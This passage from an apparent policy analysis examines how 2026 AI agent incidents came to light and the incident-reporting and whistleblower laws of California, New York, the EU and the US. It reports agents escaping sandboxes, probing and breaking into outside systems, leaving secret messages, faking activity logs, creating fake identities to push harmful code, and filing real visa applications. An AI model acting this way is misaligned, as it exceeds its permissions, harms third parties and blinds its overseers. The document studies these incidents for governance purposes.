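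Transluce, an independent laboratory, found a third set of cases in the public records of a website-scanning service. On three occasions between 25 May and 21 June, agents that could not get data from public providers in the normal way probed the providers' systems for weaknesses. None of the attempts succeeded. Transluce linked two of them to OpenAI's agents and found similar behaviour from as early as 6 March.

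More cases followed once people knew what to look for. Within days of the Reuters story, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found several other websites with signs of the same agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers still finding more.

This route worked because the agents had left traces on public websites. The researchers reconstructed the deleted wiki pages from the site's edit history, so they didn't need a source inside OpenAI or the company's permission. The moderator had seen the same posts almost three months earlier but had no obvious reason to think a government would want to know about spam on an old wiki. The posts became news only after someone connected them to a frontier developer.

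### What developers and a government disclosed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described an unrelated case on 20 July, the day the company connected its agents to Hugging Face. An internal model built for long tasks had behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught, and the company paused access to it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the model had got out of its isolated environment and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The article also describes an April case in which an Anthropic researcher challenged an early Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went beyond the request by gaining wider internet access.

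The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its old test records, but the first search missed one of the four intrusions. The company also changed its explanation. In July it attributed the incidents mainly to faulty test arrangements, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. A regulator who had read only the July report would have known the basic facts but might have worried too little about the models.

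Meta also disclosed that its systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' production systems. Mission Local mentioned this in September without giving dates. In late July, KQED had listed Meta among the developers that had disclosed no such incidents, and warned that their silence did not mean there had been none.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found incidents in its own tests. It gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI internet access and asked that the developers' cybersecurity safeguards stay off. In 10 of 122 test runs, or 8%, the models took actions that the institute had not sanctioned. In the worst case, a model invented several identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code, but the volunteer refused. This is the only entry in the table with a known denominator. The 8% applies to those test conditions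 and does not show how often released products misbehave.

### Counting the routes

Developers were the first public source for five of the ten entries, outside researchers for three, a victim for one and a government tester for one. The developers' lead would grow if each of Anthropic's four intrusions counted separately. The three entries from outside researchers may overlap, because they largely concern agents that OpenAI was running in May and June.

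Developers made many of their disclosures after someone else had gone public. Anthropic's report of its intrusions and Meta's disclosure both came after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI published a further batch of cases on 16 September, less than two weeks after the wiki story. Classing all of these as voluntary makes the developers look more forthcoming than they probably would have been if Hugging Face had kept quiet.

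No incident is known to have surfaced first through a mandatory report. OpenAI must have notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident after Hugging Face announced it, because OpenAI did not yet know of its own involvement at the time of the announcement. The AI Office received no formal notice of the wiki or RubyGems incidents. The evidence is weaker for the other incidents, because authorities may have received confidential reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the state's law.

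No first report appears to have come from an employee either. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, and an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly over safety, but the coverage describes general warnings rather than news of a particular incident. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October are not known to have made any of the first reports in the table. Employees may have given secret tips, as they may have in the corporate fraud cases that researchers credited to journalists. Lemieux and Abouzeid could not have tested this because they excluded incidents known only from the press, where a leak would usually appear.

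The count omits incidents that never became public, and most of these probably left no trace outside a developer's network. Counting only the known cases therefore exaggerates how much outsiders can discover and may understate how much depends on employees.

The wiki and RubyGems cases were both new to the public when outside researchers found them, a hint that OpenAI's earlier disclosures may have been incomplete. If OpenAI had been disclosing nearly everything, researchers should mostly have found incidents it had already described. However, two cases are far too few to estimate an underreporting rate, and researchers are more likely to publicise something new.

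### The aftermath

OpenAI changed its internal procedures first. On 26 August it promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. After the wiki story, OpenAI acknowledged that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like a security breach, and said it was working on the question with dozens of regulatory agencies. On 16 September it announced an internal framework meant to speed up such reports and published the further batch of cases alongside it.

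The framework may lead OpenAI to disclose incidents like the wiki sooner, since it no longer has to decide whether each one belongs to research or to security. But the company still decides what qualifies and can change the rules. It has cautioned that its published cases do not indicate how often misalignment occurs, so nobody could use them to track whether its models are improving.

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*). Members of Congress asked OpenAI for important records but got little, Mission Local reported. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law, asked whether the company had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this proved the need for mandatory rules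 (Fortune, 2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and on 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Whether the attack was foreseeable depends largely on what OpenAI's staff had seen in May and June and whom they told, which the outside investigators had agreed not to examine. In an American civil case the state can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, so the lawsuit may produce the first account of those weeks that doesn't come from OpenAI.

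## Which AI incidents does the law require companies to report?

California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, but state officials believe that California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. That law and similar ones in New York and Illinois cover very few incidents in which no one has been killed or injured. The European Union's AI Act covers more, but lawyers disagree about how many of the 2026 incidents fall under it.

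### California's four categories

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Under the law, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

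Every frontier developer, large or not, must report any "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
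- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

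Under these conditions, if thieves copied the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until it had led to an injury. An earlier version of the bill was broader. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators responded to opponents' concerns by limiting some categories to events that cause harm. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

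The size threshold also excludes some incidents. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model under this law, however dangerous it is. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving such models but doesn't require them to.

### Deadlines, contents and fines

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

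The 24-hour limit applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Suppose a developer loses control of a model, which then starts interfering with a hospital's computers, putting patients in danger but not yet hurting anyone. This doesn't fit the third category, because the loss of control has caused no injury. Unless the model has also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes, SB 53 requires no report, either within 24 hours or within 15 days.

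The report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* provides a confidential online portal for these reports. Members of the public can also use it, but the office has to review only the reports that developers send.

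The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office or the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

Only the Attorney General can sue a company for failing to report, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but would face no fine under SB 53 for ignoring it, because the penalty clause mentions only large ones.

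### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of SB 53's 15 days. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for developers' staff, Kodama and Chen (2026) describe the act as otherwise quite similar to SB 53, though it requires more detail in the safety plans that developers publish. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

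All three states define a critical safety incident the same way, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). New York's shorter deadline will therefore bring in some reports sooner, but it won't expand the kinds of events that companies must report. If a company discovered a reportable incident on 20 July, its report would be due on 23 July in New York and 4 August in California. None of the three states would require a report if the incident fell outside the definition.

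### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". According to Kodama and Chen, this includes any company that has used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. That threshold is a tenth of California's. These companies must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible remedies. They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities.

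The Act sets no reporting deadline in days, but the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does. Companies can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the part on safety. Meta has declined to sign and must show compliance another way, so "without undue delay" is the only deadline that clearly binds it.

| Event | First report due within |
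|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious damage to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

A company must report a death or disrupted infrastructure if it reasonably suspects that the model was a cause, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal. The first report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any advice for the authorities. The company can note anything it doesn't yet know. It then sends updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must also analyse the root cause and include any connected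 patterns it has detected, such as data on near misses. The Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

Under California law, a report on the attack on Hugging Face could have consisted of a date and a few sentences. A full report under EU law should explain why the agents behaved as they did, and its section on near misses would be a natural place to mention the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, points out that EU law doesn't require independent investigations or require companies to routinely share what they learn with other developers.

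Signatories have been expected to follow the code since August 2025, but the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules only since August 2026. It can seek fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). For a company with sales of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, far more than California's $1 million.

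### High-risk systems, and China

Article 73 of the AI Act creates a second reporting duty, separate from the one in Article 55. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the reports go to national market surveillance authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as a way to provide early warning and hold providers accountable. When it published the draft, the Commission expected the duty to apply from August 2026.

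According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the deadlines under Article 73 start once the provider sees a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident, and the first report may be incomplete. This is sensible, but it would seldom help with incidents inside a frontier developer, because Article 73 covers high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model in a hacking test is not high-risk merely because it is powerful.

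China's main reporting duty comes from its general cybersecurity rules. Since November 2025, these have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, or within one hour if the incident affects critical infrastructure. Separate rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to report illegal content they discover. Neither set is aimed at a model that misbehaves in a developer's test environment without damaging a network.

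### Hugging Face under California's definition

The Hugging Face attack clearly falls outside three of California's four categories, because it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena, writing within weeks of the attack, divide the remaining category, deception, into three elements and find each uncertain.

Arnold and Llerena first consider whether the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But they may simply have used every available means to complete the task, and in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local's summary, reports published on 26 August showed that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs comes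 close to subverting a developer's monitoring, so the case for this element is stronger now than when Arnold and Llerena wrote.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment. Their interpretation fits the text better, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI was testing for that.

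The hardest element is whether the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control, and this incident involved both, but the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena consider a break-in with limited financial harm far below that threshold. They accept that autonomous hacking ability makes worse outcomes possible, but so do most improvements in capability, so this condition would exclude almost nothing if that possibility were enough to meet it.

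A company has to report an incident only if all three elements are met. Suppose its lawyers think there is a 70% chance that the deception element is met, an 80% chance for the nature of the test and a 30% chance for catastrophic risk. If the three are independent, the chance that the incident is reportable is about 17%. A company that wanted to stay silent could reasonably argue that it doesn't have to report, even though two of the three elements are probably met.

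The state reached the same conclusion with less hesitation. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make companies report "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That argument is less convincing here than it would be if criminals had stolen an AI company's customer list, because the intruder was the developer's own model and the law exists to reveal what such models can do. Snow also spoke 16 days before the two detailed reports came out, so the state's public position rests on less evidence of deception than is now available.

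According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models or the takeover of the German wiki either. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

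### Hugging Face, the wiki and RubyGems under EU law

OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident, but specialists disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), written for a company that sells compliance training, argues that OpenAI may not have been required to report it.

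Whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face depends largely on whether one applies the code or the Act. Under the code, signatories such as OpenAI report cyberattacks within five days, so its first report was due by 25 July, five days after it linked its agents to the attack. Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as one that involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't mention cyberattacks, and it isn't clear that the damage to Hugging Face fits any of these categories. Because the code is voluntary, a company could argue that it can't create a legal duty that the Act does not contain.

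Another problem is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, as Kodama and Chen quote it, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The attack on Hugging Face involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a model that OpenAI had not released. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument that the Act did not apply. The code's reporting commitments, by contrast, apply throughout a model's life. This difference matters because most of the known incidents of 2026 happened during training or testing.

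Anyone could edit the German wiki, so OpenAI's agents did not have to break into it. The known harm was some clutter on a nearly dormant site and a volunteer's lost time. In *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (2026), Hennis concludes that the episode fell below the Act's threshold, and it is hard to see which kind of serious harm it would involve. Yet it may have been the most useful warning of the year, because it showed agents sharing answers and advice on evading restrictions in a place OpenAI did not control, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

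It is harder to decide whether the law required a report about RubyGems. The registry accepted no new accounts for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). Many programmers depend on the registry, so if OpenAI's agents caused that disruption, one could reasonably call it a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI maintains that its agents used the site only for harmless purposes, in which case there was no breach to report. Euractiv presented the missing report as a failure to follow EU rules, but acknowledged that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

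OpenAI has not published a legal explanation for treating these cases differently. The most likely explanation is that the Hugging Face attack looked like an ordinary security incident. It had a known victim and stolen credentials, and OpenAI's security team already had a procedure for disclosing such incidents. The break-in was also public by the time OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, so it had little to gain by staying silent. OpenAI had classed the wiki as a research matter, and it still disputes that anything harmful happened at RubyGems. It may also have been unaware of the RubyGems activity until researchers published their evidence.

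### The AI Office's questions

By mid-October, with these legal arguments still unsettled, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the attack on Hugging Face and the intrusions by an Anthropic model at three outside organisations. It had concluded that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises, called the requests the first test of the EU's rules.

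Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The companies' answers could fill an important gap, because the outside investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The Commission has not published the answers, so it is not yet clear how much they add.

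Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). According to Stanciuc, the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, and Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

Even so, the requests show the value of a power to ask follow-up questions. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can review a report and pass it on, but it can't make the company answer questions about it. The European requests are also limited, because they came to light three months after the attack on Hugging Face and concerned incidents that everybody already knew about.

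### Requiring the answer before the report

California's fourth category requires a developer to report deception that demonstrates a greater catastrophic risk, but the developer usually has to investigate before it can tell whether a model was deceptive or how much the risk has grown. Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting system should produce this information instead of requiring it in advance. The form makes the problem worse by also requiring the developer to explain why the incident qualifies.

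The Hugging Face attack shows that the reporting deadline can come too early. If the attack had been reportable, OpenAI's 15 days would have run from about 20 July to 4 August. By then, much of the evidence needed to decide whether the attack was reportable had not been published, and some had probably not been analysed. The outside investigators did not finish their visits until 16 August.

A duty of this kind can also reward developers for not investigating. A developer that sees something odd but never reads the transcripts may never establish that its model was deceptive, and so never have to report it to the state.

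Drug regulators dealt with part of this problem decades ago. Under the American rule, a company can report an adverse event without first deciding whether its drug caused it. An equivalent rule for AI would require a report when a model *may* have deceived its developer, before anyone has determined whether it did. EU law already has a similar rule for deaths and disrupted infrastructure, where a reasonable suspicion that the model was a cause is enough to require a report.

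The analogy is limited, though, because the American drug rule excludes most near misses. If legislators copied it exactly, they would still learn nothing about an agent that escaped from its test environment and hurt nobody. To cover such cases, an AI rule would have to drop the requirements for proof of cause and for actual harm.

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena would include model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. More broadly, they suggest requiring reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or reveal failures of safety or security. The message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May and the wiki would probably both have met these criteria. But deciding what is "unexpected" also requires judgement.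 The on-call staff who saw agents using a message board in June thought the test could continue, and they might not have thought a report was necessary either.

The obvious objection to a lower threshold is that it would produce too many reports. In UK AI Security Institute tests with some safeguards off, models took unsanctioned actions in 8% of runs. At that rate, 10,000 similar runs would produce 800 reports, most of them trivial, and California's emergency office would have to review every one. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring rapid notice only for the most severe incidents and letting companies report the rest periodically, in aggregated form. They would also let the agency adjust the definition as it learns which events matter. This seems workable, though someone at the company would still have to decide which incidents were severe enough for rapid notice.

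### Washington's demand

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but the White House has begun to demand reports. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the incident that prompted this. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

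None of California's four categories would cover this incident. The model hurt nobody, and there is no sign that it tried to deceive Anthropic. A government would still want to know that a model had sent false forms to a real department, especially since it happened again three months later.

The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later it asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting incidents to the federal government. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for incidents and responding to them. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

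SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal standard in place of the state's own if the federal one is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer could then meet its duty to California by following the federal standard, even if that standard doesn't require any report to the state.

### California's first summary

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The state's register of such documents, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. Because the individual reports are exempt from public records requests, the summary may be the public's only regular account of them.

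The summary will probably contain little. The office must combine the information and remove companies' names, and because there are only a handful of frontier developers, almost any detail about an incident could identify the company. The summary may well list zero incidents, since officials have already decided that the best-known incident of the year did not qualify. Zero could mean that no model caused a death or seriously deceived its developer, or that a developer decided that a doubtful case fell outside the definition. Readers couldn't tell which, just as the FDA's database could not show them the cases that Novo Nordisk's staff had rejected.

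When critics pointed to the Hugging Face attack, Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", Mission Local reported. The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, also starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department has no duty to consider whether the definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow.

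## What can an employee of an AI company safely report, and to whom?

In most American states, the law gives more protection to employees who report a crime than to those who report a danger. This matters for frontier AI because few of the hazards are illegal. For example, OpenAI had no duty to tell California about the message board that its staff saw agents using in June 2026, and an employee who told the state anyway might have had no protection against dismissal. California has closed part of this gap, and Congress has been considering bills that would close more of it. The European Union has its own reporting channel.

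### Dangers that break no law

No single federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide by the AI law think tank LawAI. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries, such as railroads and food, but none for AI. Staff of publicly traded AI companies may have some protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but the disclosure must involve securities or shareholder fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

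Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so most people who build frontier models depend on California law for protection. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of any federal, state or local law. They can report it to a government agency, or to someone inside the company who has the power to deal with it.

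LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model after a safety test shows that, with a little "jailbreaking" (prompting that gets around its safeguards), the model gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If the release broke no law, section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who warned the government. The general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois would be more useful, because they also cover a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Until 2026, the employee would therefore have been better protected working in New York than in San Francisco.

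### What California added

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers (text on FindLaw). A frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53's rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). Because the law requires only reasonable cause, an employee who turns out to be wrong can still be protected.

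Under California's SB 53, a covered employee can report to the state's Attorney General (who runs a hotline), a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law doesn't define "federal authority", so the term may not include members of Congress. The law doesn't expressly protect anyone who tells the public, even if the danger is imminent. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has created a danger without breaking the law.

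Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports and its responses quarterly with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this section if the company identified them and retaliated. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify who wrote an anonymous report.

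The rules for a lawsuit favour the employee, who has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal or other penalty. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can grant temporary relief before the trial and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other staff.

The fines are much weaker. LawAI puts the maximum for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. A lawsuit could cost the company more, because employees can recover damages and legal fees (Greenberg Traurig, *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector*, 2025).

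These protections apply only at companies that meet SB 53's threshold for training compute. In January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large enough that the law required it to have the anonymous channel. The list may have grown since, but an employee at another company would have to know how much training compute it had used before relying on the law.

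### Who counts as a covered employee

The law defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (FindLaw). An early version of the bill protected both employees and contractors. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the final definition "quite narrow".

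How many employees SB 53 leaves unprotected depends on how courts read it. LawAI explains that a narrow reading might cover only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. A broad reading could cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, because the law's whistleblower section counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if it causes only a loss of property. (The company's duty to report a theft applies only if someone dies or is injured.) LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to safety probably qualify. A researcher who trains models and happens to notice something alarming might not be protected.

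Any employee can still use section 1102.5 to report a violation of the law, including the new legal duties that SB 53 gave developers, so the criticism that most staff have no protection goes too far. An accountant at a large developer, for example, could report that it had hidden a critical safety incident, misled the public about a catastrophic risk or ignored its own published safety plan. The criticism is much stronger for contractors, since neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 covers them. Developers often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses, which is the sort of work that uncovers hazards.

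There is a reasonable case for narrow coverage. The people who manage these risks are best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. An agency with few AI experts would then have fewer mistaken tips to check. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of the rival's employees. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it.

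But the worries about secrecy are reasons to limit what people disclose and to whom, and SB 53 already does that by not protecting disclosures to the press. They don't explain why a contractor who speaks in confidence to the Attorney General should have less protection than an employee. The better explanation may be political. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that AI companies strongly opposed SB 1047, the earlier California bill, which defined employees more broadly. None of them openly opposed SB 53.

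### The bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever the size of the company's models, who report violations of federal law connected with AI or security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI. It would also protect those who report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger.

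The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and managers, but not to journalists. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could sue in federal court if the department took more than 180 days to decide. Those who won would get their jobs back with double back pay. Contracts could not waive these rights or require private arbitration of the dispute.

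Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to the words "failure to appropriately respond", because an employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had dealt with it badly. The company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial. They also note that the bill covers violations of federal law only. An employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California's protections.

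BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists no action on the bill since the Senate sent it to a committee on the day it was introduced. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes this as the proposal's best chance of a vote. It also mentions a third set of protections, in a draft called the Great American AI Act. This appears to be the draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If so, it might weaken California's protections while adding federal ones. In late August all three were still proposals.

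Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, sponsored a bill that would give whistleblowers part of any fine resulting from their reports, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Like the SEC's awards, the bill would pay nothing for most near misses.

### Reporting to the European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, but its protection for reports about the AI Act was not due to start until 2 August 2026. The AI Office launched a secure online tool for these reports in November 2025, so for about eight months people could report breaches of the Act without that specific protection.

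Like section 1102.5, the directive is limited to breaches of law. However, the AI Act makes more hazards reportable by requiring providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who finds that the company has ignored a dangerous test result may well have a breach to report.

The directive is more generous than American law in several other ways. It covers contractors, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation. It also protects people who go public, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. According to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), the authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch believe that the expectation that nobody will act is what mainly deters whistleblowers, and deadlines like these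 should help.

An engineer in San Francisco could use the AI Office's tool, but would probably struggle to enforce European protections against an American employer. The directive is most useful to staff in the developers' European offices.

### Contracts, shares and visas

Legal protection may not be enough if an employee could lose a lot of money by speaking up. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and so risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. According to LawAI, the agreement would have banned even criticism based on public facts. After the terms became public, OpenAI apologised and promised to drop them from future contracts, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right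 to warn" about AI.

OpenAI changed its paperwork, but the law that had allowed those contracts changed less. American courts usually enforce agreements that adults sign freely. They may refuse to enforce one against a genuine whistleblower, but an employee can't be sure of that in advance. Sayidali and colleagues cite a report by the US government's audit office, which found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. The SEC can punish a company merely for imposing such an agreement, and it obtained an $18 million penalty in one case. SB 53 similarly forbids frontier developers to enter into contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures, whereas the federal bill would help employees only after they had spoken.

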